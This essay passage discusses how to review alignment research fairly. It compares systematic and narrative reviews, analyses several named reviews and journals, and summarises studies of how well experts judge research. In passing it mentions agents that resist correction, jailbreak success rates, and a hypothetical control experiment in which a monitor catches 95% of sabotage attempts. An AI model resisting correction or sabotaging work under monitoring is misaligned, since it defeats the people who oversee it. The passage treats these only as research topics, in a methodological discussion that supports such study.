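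### What readers can do with written rules

Written rules help readers find bias, though they don't remove it. If a review reaches a strange conclusion, a reader can go back through the search, screening and extraction to see where it came from. Rules also let critics count omissions, because any paper that meets the inclusion criteria but isn't in the review is a mistake. A narrative reviewer who leaves out the same paper has broken no rule, so a critic can only say that it should have been included.

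Readers can also test a conclusion by changing a rule, for example by including unpublished studies or weighting quality differently. Greenhalgh calls these checks "what ifs", and the technical name is sensitivity analysis. If the conclusion holds, readers can trust it more. Two teams that disagree can try each other's rules to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about what to count.

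Explicit review methods only work if different people apply the rules in roughly the same way. Oxman, Guyatt and colleagues (1991) tested this by having nine judges, in three groups, score 36 review articles on the quality index. The coefficient of agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement, was above 0.5 in all but four of 40 comparisons and above 0.7 in 24. That is reasonable but far from perfect, and the main shortcoming users noted was that applying the index takes judgment.

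Clear rules might let less experienced people do some of the reviewing. BestBETs' *What's the evidence for evidence-based medicine?* mentions a case study in which experts did worse than a junior colleague at picking out the relevant papers from a search. One case is weak evidence, but it supports having more than one person screen the papers.

### *AI Safety for Everyone*

The largest test of these methods close to alignment is Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They were responding to the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk from advanced AI, and they asked two questions. Which risks, from a system's design to its decommissioning, does AI safety research address? And what have researchers proposed to reduce those risks? They followed guidelines that Kitchenham and Charters wrote for systematic reviews in software engineering, and added snowballing:

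1. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". By 1 November 2023 this had produced 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates.
2. To catch important preprints, they snowballed from 11 papers that they identified as highly influential, among them the original proposal for debate. This added 117.
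3. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts. They excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383, about 14% of the total.
4. They read these papers, added their own keywords to the ones the papers came with, and sorted them by risk and method.

They ended up with eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", meaning that a system performs badly on mislabeled, corrupted or unusual data. The second was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model works inside. The smallest group was "undesirable behavior", which included self-modifying agents, agents that resist correction, and papers that discuss existential risk directly. They put mesa-optimization and the mismatch between an agent's goals and people's preferences under "lack of control enforcement", which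 ranked in the middle.

Most of the proposals were practical. The largest category was algorithms tested on data, such as those that make classifiers robust to noise or remove the influence of particular training data. Methods for training agents more safely were another large group. About 10% of the papers gave algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research continues the older engineering tradition of making technology safe, and that this breadth challenges the view that the field is primarily about existential risk.

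The published search string lets a reader question that conclusion. "Robust" is one of the three safety words, and statisticians and engineers have long used it for methods that cope with noise and outliers. Noise may therefore have ranked first partly because the search favored papers about it. The printed string also appears to spell "decommission" with one "m", so that term would miss papers that use the correct spelling. The error probably excluded few papers, since a paper needed only one of many lifecycle words, and "system" and "model" were among them. A narrative reviewer could have leaned toward robustness or forgotten decommissioning in the same way, but readers could not have traced the problem to a particular word.

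The search's omissions matter more. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and they included preprints only through snowballing. They acknowledge both limits and call the forums central to discussion in some communities, which are also the ones most concerned with existential risk. The review therefore shows that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on ordinary safety problems, but it can't show how much of all AI safety research is about existential risk, because the search skipped many of the places where people write about it.

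### Tracing the papers in the safety-case review

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* is a better example of a selection that can be checked step by step, because the team reports enough numbers to trace where its papers came from. The team found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries. It also picked nine papers on AI safety cases by hand and snowballed from them, which gave another 807. It then removed 264 duplicates and unsuitable items such as editorials, 1,588 papers that met an exclusion criterion, and 113 that failed the inclusion criteria.

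That leaves 77 papers. The team states that 41 came from the database search, so the other 36 must have come from the hand-picked papers. The team then followed the references in those 41 papers and found 1,070 more, of which it kept 46.

| Route | Papers found | Papers kept before the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 1,235 | 41 |
| Snowballing from nine hand-picked papers | 807 | 36 |
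| Snowballing from the 41 database papers | 1,070 | 46 |
| Total | 3,112 | 123 |

Finally, the team scored each of the 123 papers on eleven questions about quality and relevance, and dropped 11 with low averages, leaving 112. It doesn't report how it had found those 11, so the database search directly supplied between 30 and 41 of the final papers, or roughly a third. Someone who read only the words "systematic review" might have guessed a much larger share.

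The team used its judgment at several points. It chose the nine starting papers and gave a short reason for each. It kept several papers that aren't about AI because it considered their principles of safety argument foundational. It discussed 16 papers with middling quality scores and kept them all. It also added seven papers through a later targeted search because it already knew, or suspected, that they mattered. Those seven brought the total to 119, so the main procedure missed at least seven of the papers the team wanted, or about 6%.

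The team also seems to have broken its own rules. One exclusion criterion bars reviews of other studies, yet the list of selected papers includes a bibliometric analysis of the literature on safety-argument patterns, a systematic mapping study and an extended systematic literature review. Another bars gray literature, which includes theses by Greenhalgh's definition, but the list contains a doctoral dissertation. These exceptions may be justified, but anyone can find them by comparing the list with the criteria, and can then check whether the results change without those papers.

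The review was also about five months out of date when it appeared, because the team collected its papers in August 2025 and published in January 2026. The number of relevant papers had risen sharply in 2024 and 2025, so a five-month gap matters more than it would in a settled field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search was more than a year old by the time they published.

Medicine hasn't worked out how to keep systematic reviews up to date either. Rennie and Chalmers admitted in 2009 that no organization had managed it, including the Cochrane Collaboration, an international body that researchers founded in 1993 to produce and maintain such reviews. An expert who reads new alignment papers every week can respond much faster, but with a recorded search, someone else can continue from August 2025 without guessing what the first team covered.

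### Can rules make a poor question look rigorous?

The main objection to explicit methods is that a team can follow every rule and still produce a useless review. Greenhalgh and her co-authors made this point about telehealth trials in 2018, and in 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained that researchers were mass-producing redundant and misleading systematic reviews. Medical researchers do produce many of them, as the title of *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day* indicates. But the same article reports that narrative reviews had multiplied even faster, so overproduction is hardly specific to systematic reviews.

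The worry about poor questions is harder to answer. Suppose a donor learns from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh that more papers address noise and outliers than any other risk, and decides to fund work on noise. The count may be accurate, but it measures what people publish on, and Wentworth's complaint is that people publish on whatever makes progress easy to show. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't claim that the most studied risk is the most important, but a ranking drawn from 383 papers looks authoritative, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a list of priorities.

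Rules can also produce a false answer to a good question. Greenhalgh describes a spoof by Carl Counsell and colleagues, who rolled red, white and green dice and treated each color as a different therapy for stroke. Overall, the "trials" showed no significant benefit. Then they made the kinds of choices real reviewers make. They dropped several negative trials, as happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. They set aside the red dice, which in hindsight looked harmful. They excluded other trials for poor methodological quality. Each step sounded plausible, and by the end dice therapy showed a highly significant effect.

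Reviewers in medicine have made this kind of mistake. A meta-analysis found that intravenous magnesium helped heart attack patients, but a later trial with 58,000 patients found no benefit. Researchers afterwards blamed unpublished negative results, weak small trials and differences between the patients. This happened even though the trials were randomized and all counted deaths. Alignment experiments are harder to compare because they use different models, tasks and measures, so a team reviewing them should expect to make such mistakes more often.

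Supporters of explicit rules can accept all of this and still argue that hidden rules are worse. A reader who sees that a review excluded the red dice can put them back in and see the effect disappear. In a narrative review, the reader might never learn that the red dice existed. Greenhalgh gives the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist who quoted selectively from the medical literature to support his theory that vitamin C helps people live longer and feel better. Paul Knipschild and colleagues later searched the literature systematically and found that one or two trials did strongly suggest the vitamin could prevent colds, but far more showed no benefit. Pauling was an expert, but his readers could not see what he had left out until someone else did the search.

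The reply also applies to poor questions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their questions, so a critic can object that they should have asked which risks matter rather than which ones researchers study. But this is only an argument against hiding the rules. An expert who recorded where they looked and why they left papers out would give readers most of the same protection, though they would also have to do much of the same work.

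## Ways to combine expert judgment with a stated procedure

People who hold the middle position want expert reviewers to write their judgments down and let people who see the field differently test them.

### Mapping each research tradition in its own terms

*How to Spread Good Ideas* (Greenhalgh et al., 2004) reviews research on how new ideas and practices spread through health services, with separate sections on development studies, health promotion, evidence-based medicine, complexity theory and several branches of organizational research. Researchers in these fields defined innovation differently and had different standards for a good study of it. A single set of quality criteria would have favored whichever field's standards it resembled.

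The team's solution was the meta-narrative review, which it introduced in *Storylines of research in diffusion of innovation* (2005). Borrowing Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the team sorted 1,024 sources by research tradition and studied how each tradition's "storyline" unfolded over time. The method goes roughly like this:

1. People from several disciplines form the team. They start with a broad question and arrange for outsiders to criticize the work as it goes along.
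2. They browse and ask around to learn which traditions have studied the topic. Then they use snowballing and database searches to find each tradition's founding works and the later studies that built on them.
3. For each tradition, they map what its researchers took the problem to be, which theories and methods they used, what they counted as good work, and how all this changed.
4. They judge each study by the standards of its own tradition and extract its findings.
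5. They take the parts of the question one at a time and describe what each tradition contributes. Where two traditions contradict each other, they ask whether the researchers measured different things or started from different assumptions, and they report the disagreement as a finding.
6. They work out the practical recommendations with the people who will use the review.

Suppose a team used this method to ask whether a developer could tell that a model was deceiving it. Agent foundations and AI control would both count as traditions. The team would judge agent foundations work by whether the definitions are precise, the proofs valid and the assumptions plausible for a real system. It would judge AI control work by whether the simulated saboteur tried hard enough and how much the safeguards reduced useful work.

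Suppose a control experiment finds that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts, and a theorist objects that the result won't carry over to a much more capable model. A meta-analysis could include the 95% figure but not the objection. The meta-narrative team would record the underlying disagreement about whether today's models are a good guide to later ones, and could then look for evidence on it.

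Meta-narrative review is probably better at finding cruxes than at finding dead ends. It judges each study by the standards of its own tradition, which is fair to the researchers but too lenient when those standards are poor. A review of this kind would report Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting as one more storyline, and someone would still have to decide whether he is right.

The team also has to decide what counts as a tradition. AI control could be its own tradition or a recent branch of machine-learning security, and the choice affects whose standards apply. But the method makes such choices visible. Greenhalgh's team widened its inclusion criteria partway through to cover overview articles and landmark studies from outside health care that had important lessons for theory or method. It explained the change in print, so readers can judge whether it was reasonable.

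### *EvalSafetyGap*, a systematic narrative review

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review near alignment, combines the two approaches differently. It covers two kinds of research that people usually review separately. One examines whether benchmark scores measure what they are supposed to, and the other examines how models go wrong when developers train them on an imperfect reward. Ulurmak and Kurban treat both as cases in which a measure improves but the thing it stands for may not. They sort 373 studies into eight streams of evidence, including jailbreaks, interpretability and the use of language models as judges.

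One review follows PRISMA but is called a "systematic narrative review" because the streams of research it covers are too different to pool. An average could mislead even within one stream. For example, if one jailbreak study allows the attacker a single attempt and another allows a hundred, the mean of their success rates doesn't describe the result of either study.

The reviewers combined the studies by judgment, under written rules. For each attack, they recorded the target model, who or what judged success, what access the attacker had, and the number of attempts. If a paper left these details out, they drew only a weaker claim from it. They also distinguished between what a study measured, what its authors inferred, and what the review used it to support. An expert could adopt these rules without giving up any freedom to interpret the studies.

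The numbers in their selection are worth a closer look:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,734 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 2,207 |
| Read at source or in full | 389 |
| Included | 373 |

Screening by title and abstract removed 1,818 records, and the closer reading removed only 16. One ground for exclusion at the first stage was that a paper made no contribution to measurement in evaluation and safety, which is hard to judge from an abstract. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent screening by a second person to future updates, so nobody knows how often another reader would have chosen differently.

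They also report 1,605 raw records from Scopus and 892 from Web of Science. If the total of 2,734 includes these, all the other listed sources together supplied only 237, even though they include arXiv and OpenReview, a site that machine-learning conferences use for peer review. The list does not include LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

Ulurmak and Kurban put the exact queries, the flow diagram and the reasons for exclusion in a supplement, but readers have to ask the corresponding author for the protocol. Without it, they can't check whether the rules changed during the review.

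### SANRA, a short test for narrative reviews

An expert who wants to write an ordinary narrative review could at least try to do well on SANRA, the quality scale that medical editors developed for them. It has six items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points:

- whether the review justifies its importance to readers
- whether it states concrete aims or questions
- whether it describes the literature search
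- whether references support the key statements
- whether the scientific reasoning is sound
- whether it presents the data appropriately

When three raters tried the scale on 30 manuscripts, the average score was 6 out of 12. The raters agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

SANRA is quick to use, and it would catch reviews that don't mention a search. But a review that loses both points for its search can still score 10 out of 12. No item covers whether the reviewer left out important work or has a stake in one of the agendas, so a partisan who writes carefully could get full marks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a selection is fair, although a very low one should worry a reader.

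### Judgment by committee

A larger group can divide the judgment among its members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), more than 100 experts contributed and, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content.

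Governments take part in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* through a separate advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated one representative. The panel advises the chair and gave only technical feedback on this edition. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The report also refers readers to a public document of principles and procedures, which is meant to make the process open.

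A nominee who dislikes a passage can object to it but can't block it. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. Giving the writers the final say makes it harder for a government to weaken a finding, but it also lets the chair and writers decide how much of a critic's objection to include.

The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, as the chair's office notes in the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The secretariat provides operational support, and disclosing its link to the government lets readers decide how much that link matters.

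A committee of 100 people is less likely than one reviewer to overlook a whole school of thought. But when they all share responsibility for a text, a reader can't tell from the list of names who doubted which sentence. For example, they might all accept the sentence "current methods may not scale", though some may mean that the methods need more work and others that the whole approach will fail. A donor would fund different projects depending on which group is right, so a signed disagreement would be more useful than the agreed sentence.

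### A journal that publishes its reviewers' judgments

Until recently, alignment had no journal to do this sorting. *The Alignment Journal*, which announced its plans in 2026, aims to review foundational work that machine-learning conferences serve poorly. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that it was open for submissions.

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions at the Alignment Journal, and they set policy by consensus until the journal adopts a formal system of governance. For most papers, a senior editor recruits an action editor to run the review. The full board hears appeals, and a member of the advisory board can act as an ombudsman for complaints against the editors. The journal lists papers under review on its homepage, where researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers. This should help the editors find qualified people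 they don't already know.

The editors require papers to be correct and to improve understanding of intelligent systems. Papers should also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That last criterion is a written rule, but applying it takes research taste, so no search string could do it. The editors also want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, which resembles Wentworth's test of whether work is general enough to last.

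The Alignment Journal rejects surveys "without deep synthesis" before review, so a bare catalogue of papers would probably fail. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, a literature review that passed this stage, covers 23 proposals for keeping control of superintelligent AI, including debate and interpretability, and focuses on their limitations. It had two of the three reviewers it needed when submissions opened.

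The journal's review summary, originally called the "reviewer abstract", may be its most useful feature for anyone reviewing the field. For each paper the journal accepts, a reviewer writes a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. In a trial at the ODYSSEY conference in 2025, reviewers were instructed to describe a paper's deficiencies explicitly instead of calling it weak, so that readers wouldn't have to trust anyone's reputation.

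In one of these, Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent has reason to change how it makes decisions. Herrmann thought the paper's definition of a fair decision problem might be its main contribution. He warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers looking for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. He also pointed out that the framework makes no distinction between two copies of an agent that see different things and one agent that could have seen either. That suits some decision theories better than others, so the framework can't easily settle which theory is right. Herrmann signed the review, and with this last point he came about as close to stating a crux as a short summary allows.

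The Alignment Journal plans to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, although the authors may publish the review conversation. The journal concedes that a reviewer could still unjustly block a good paper without being identified. It therefore explains its acceptances much better than its rejections, and critics of expert selection worry mostly about rejections.

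The journal's scope also excludes some work. A commenter on the first announcement argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. An organizer replied that publishing in fields with less objective criteria is risky for a new journal, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. The organizer also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters. Both points seem partly right, but they conflict because a new institution needs standards that outsiders respect, and pre-paradigmatic work is the least likely to meet them.

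### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Readers still can't tell from any of this how much a review has left out. Petticrew thinks teams should sometimes repeat an existing systematic review, because choice and judgment affect systematic reviews too. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists of papers can be used to make a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations when they mark some fish, release them, and check how many of the next catch have marks.

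Say that reviewer A lists 60 important works, reviewer B lists 50, and 30 works are on both lists.

1. B found 30 of A's 60 works, or half.
2. If B is equally good at finding works that A missed, B found half of all the important works.
3. B's list has 50 works, so the total should be about 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap: 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.
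4. Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different works, so both missed about 20.

Even if everything goes well the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 8 works from chance alone.

Step 2 is the weak point because it assumes that a work on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's. Reviewers from the same circle read the same forums and hear the same recommendations, so they tend to find the same works and miss the same ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small.

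Suppose there are 160 important works, but the reviewers' circle discusses only 100 of them. A lists 60 of those and B lists 50, independently of each other, so we would expect the lists to share 30. The formula again gives 100, which is the number of works their circle discusses, and so implies that the reviewers missed only 20. They actually missed 80, because the 60 works that nobody in their circle mentions could not have appeared on either list.

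Reviewers from rival schools can cause the opposite error. If A and B each avoid the other school's work and share only 10 items, the formula gives 60 × 50 / 10 = 300, which may be far too high. It would make sense to use several pairs of reviewers, some from the same school and some from different ones, and to distrust the estimate if their totals differ widely.

Alignment poses a further problem because people disagree about what is important. B may have read and rejected a work A included, and the formula would count it as one B never found. The reviewers need to agree on rough inclusion criteria first, and each should keep a list of the works they considered and rejected. A critic who thinks a paper is missing can then check that list to see whether to dispute the reviewer's judgment or simply send the paper.

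### What these safeguards cost

Careful judgment takes time, and experts have little time to spare. The trial at the ODYSSEY conference cost about $850 per paper for two or three paid reviews and one reviewer abstract. The Alignment Journal expects to spend around $3,000 per paper on reviewers, which it considers reasonable because it thinks a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That seems right for a journal that selects a modest number of papers. But commissioning reviews for all 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* would cost about $317,000, even at the conference's price. A reviewer of the whole field can afford such reviews only for the few works that matter most to the conclusions, and choosing those works also takes judgment.

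A less obvious drawback is blandness. The conference's instructions asked reviewers to avoid any overall assessment and suggested that they post strong praise or criticism on social media instead. This makes the summaries fairer, but a donor with limited time might reasonably want to know whether Herrmann thought the paper was good.

Compromise can also hide the main disagreements between reviewers and authors. The authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw their paper if they object to it, and the editor is supposed to look for wording both sides can accept. A reviewer who thinks a paper's main assumption is false may end up writing that it "requires careful scrutiny". The organizers had worried about conflict between authors and reviewers at the conference but found very little. Perhaps the reviewers were fair and the authors reasonable, or perhaps the reviewers held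 back, and readers can't tell which from the finished summaries.

A review can limit the damage by collecting opinions before anyone discusses them. The Alignment Journal plans to give reviewers an AI-written report on a paper only after they have filed their own, so that it doesn't anchor them. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, a tool for choosing which social-science and policy research to send for public evaluation, can hide existing scores until a person has rated the paper. If an alignment review published first ratings like these beside the agreed text, readers could see where the reviewers had disagreed before settling on the wording.

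## How well experts can tell promising research from dead ends

Safeguards on expert judgment are worth the money and time only if experts can tell promising research from dead ends. Oxman and Guyatt studied how experts summarize existing evidence. Choosing among alignment agendas is harder because reviewers have to predict evidence that nobody has yet.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professional intuition goes wrong. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied people whose intuition works well, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. In 2009 they published the result of several years spent working out where they disagreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found that they agreed about most of it. Both think a skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something about the situation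 calls up what the expert has learned from earlier cases. This can only happen under two conditions:

- **Regularity.** The situation has to contain cues that reliably go with what happens next.
- **Feedback.** The expert needs long practice, with results that arrive quickly and are hard to misread.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, because a price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Neither do long-term political forecasters. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges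 only under conditions that researchers can specify.

An expert's confidence is weak evidence that the conditions hold. When Kahneman served in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident.

Reviewers of alignment research get feedback on some kinds of judgment much sooner than on others. A reviewer who thinks a proof has a gap can write to the author and may find out within a week. A reviewer who expects a jailbreak defense to fail may have to wait a few months for somebody to break it. But a reviewer who thinks debate will still work on systems far more capable than people has to wait until such systems exist, and even then learns about only one research agenda.

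Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise". They think it is normal in most professions and leads to overconfidence. An alignment researcher whose predictions about experiments usually come true could easily feel as sure about which agenda will matter in the end, even though they have had no chance to learn how to predict that.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients. An influential reviewer could make a milder version of this mistake. If donors fund the research agendas the reviewer praises, those agendas will attract people and produce papers, and the praise will look justified even if the work makes no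 progress on alignment.

Written rules wouldn't necessarily choose better than experts, even though simple formulas often beat professionals. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in about half and professionals in only eight, with no difference in the rest. Much of the formulas' advantage came from treating similar cases the same way every time. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, and conditions that won't soon change, and alignment agendas offer very little of any of these.

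### Do experts' biases cancel out what they know?

The people who know most about debate are the ones working on it, so a donor who asks for their opinion may get a biased one. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied this problem at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. She linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that scored them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

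Li could separate bias from knowledge because they have different effects. If reviewers favor their own area, applicants close to them gain whether their applications are strong or weak. If reviewers know more about their own area, they can tell strong applications from weak ones, so strong applicants close to them gain and weak ones lose.

To use this idea, Li needed to know how good every application was, including the rejected ones. NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if they don't get the grant. She therefore matched applications to papers that came out soon afterwards and counted the papers' citations.

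Reviewers also tend to cite good scientists more, so closeness could look like an advantage when it is a sign of quality. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar.

Li found that reviewers favored applicants close to them but were also better at recognizing good research in their own area. Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. If committees had treated close applicants like everyone else, they would have removed the bias but also lost the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge, and Li estimated that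 the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3%.

In the published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning they are at least as large. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li added that the bias still matters, partly because a clubby field can put off newcomers.

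A donor who barred everyone working on debate from reviewing debate research would probably lose useful information. But alignment reviewers may judge less accurately than NIH reviewers, because NIH committees often assessed research that was nearly finished, while someone assessing a new alignment agenda may have little more than an argument and a plan.

Citations are also a doubtful measure. Researchers often cite others in their own area, and they may keep doing so for years even if the whole area is a dead end. Li's method can show that reviewers recognize the better work within an area, but not whether the area was worth funding. *TastyBench*, a test of research taste in AI models, measured how fast papers gather citations but reports that this measure may be flawed.

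### Experts sort better than they rank

In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested how much whether a paper is accepted depends on who reviews it. They sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

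The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Expert judgment did better than chance but was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. A smaller version of the experiment in 2014 gave similar figures.

Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, but accepted only 15% of the papers the other rejected. Rejection looks more reliable partly because the committees rejected most papers, so their rejections would often have matched by chance.

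The committees disagreed most about the top papers. One set of committees picked 29 papers to highlight with a talk, the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues think a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Lab Manager, a trade publication, reported a similar pattern in a study of NIH grants by Casadevall and colleagues. Review scores could separate the top 20% of grants from those below the middle, but within the top 20%, they did little to predict which projects would be cited most.

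Readers should treat an expert's list of the year's ten best alignment papers as approximate. The same expert's rough division of papers into those worth reading and those to skip is probably more reliable.

Agreement between the committees is limited evidence, since both could be wrong about the same paper. Some disagreement is also reasonable. A committee that marked a paper as borderline was admitting that the decision could have gone the other way, and if these cases count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16%. All of these reviewers were also judging finished papers, including the results.

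### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described pairs of research ideas without their results and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as jailbreaking a model, and the answers came from published conference papers. For the human test, they recruited 25 natural language processing researchers to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew, including alignment. Five people judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

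The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. When Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact, accuracy rose only to 60%.

These experts may have more skill than the test could detect. With 45 pairs, the result is consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also difficult, and both ideas in each had made it into a published comparison, so an expert who is good at spotting hopeless ideas had little chance to show it.

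A language model did better after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, it scored about 52% on the full set.

In Kahneman and Klein's terms, this suggests that the environment is fairly regular and that the experts had too little feedback. The model learned from 6,000 outcomes, far more than a researcher sees from their own projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Nobody could collect outcomes this way for alignment agendas, because no leaderboard ranks debate against agent foundations.

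Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested expert ratings by having people carry out the ideas. Expert reviewers had already rated a set of research ideas, some by human experts and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then assigned one idea at random to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average ratings out of 10:

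| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The experts had clearly preferred the AI's ideas, but the advantage disappeared once people tried them. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead, though with 43 projects that difference could be luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study provides little evidence about the ideas today's models produce. It provides better evidence about the reviewers, who were impressed by proposals that turned out to be weak.

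The steady average score for the human ideas' effectiveness doesn't show that reviewers predicted each idea's score well, because individual scores can rise and fall without changing the average. Si and colleagues found that ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Part of that weak correlation may come from disagreement between reviewers rather than bad predictions, since different people gave the two sets of ratings and the NeurIPS experiment shows that experts disagree even when they read the same paper.

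### What AI safety researchers agree about

The test closest to alignment reviewing is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for experimental safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

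Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been part of the conversation. Before discussion, it matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% across all the revised judgments, but agreement was 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident.

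The recorded conversations show why people disagreed:

- In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, for instance about whether a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave.
- In 21% they put different weights on importance, tractability and novelty.
- In 17% one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

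When two reviewers disagree because one has misread the research, they can clear it up within minutes by talking. But they often disagree because they have different expectations about how future systems will behave, which conversation can't settle. A reviewer who disagrees with a colleague should therefore say whether the disagreement is about what the research says or how future systems will behave.

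Even high agreement wouldn't have shown that the researchers were right. Wen and colleagues report that individual experts sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, although the majority did no better than chance. The 75% also overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would side with their majority 69% of the time.

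### Experiments with a score

An AI model has already beaten experts at one part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well people and models choose experiments once somebody else has chosen the problem. There are eight tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model on or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run works like this:

1. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words.
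2. A separate AI model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
3. The person or model studies the report and designs the next experiment.
4. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip used for AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing the experts and models needed to reach the same score. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost less, averaging $282 per run against $9,123 for an expert.

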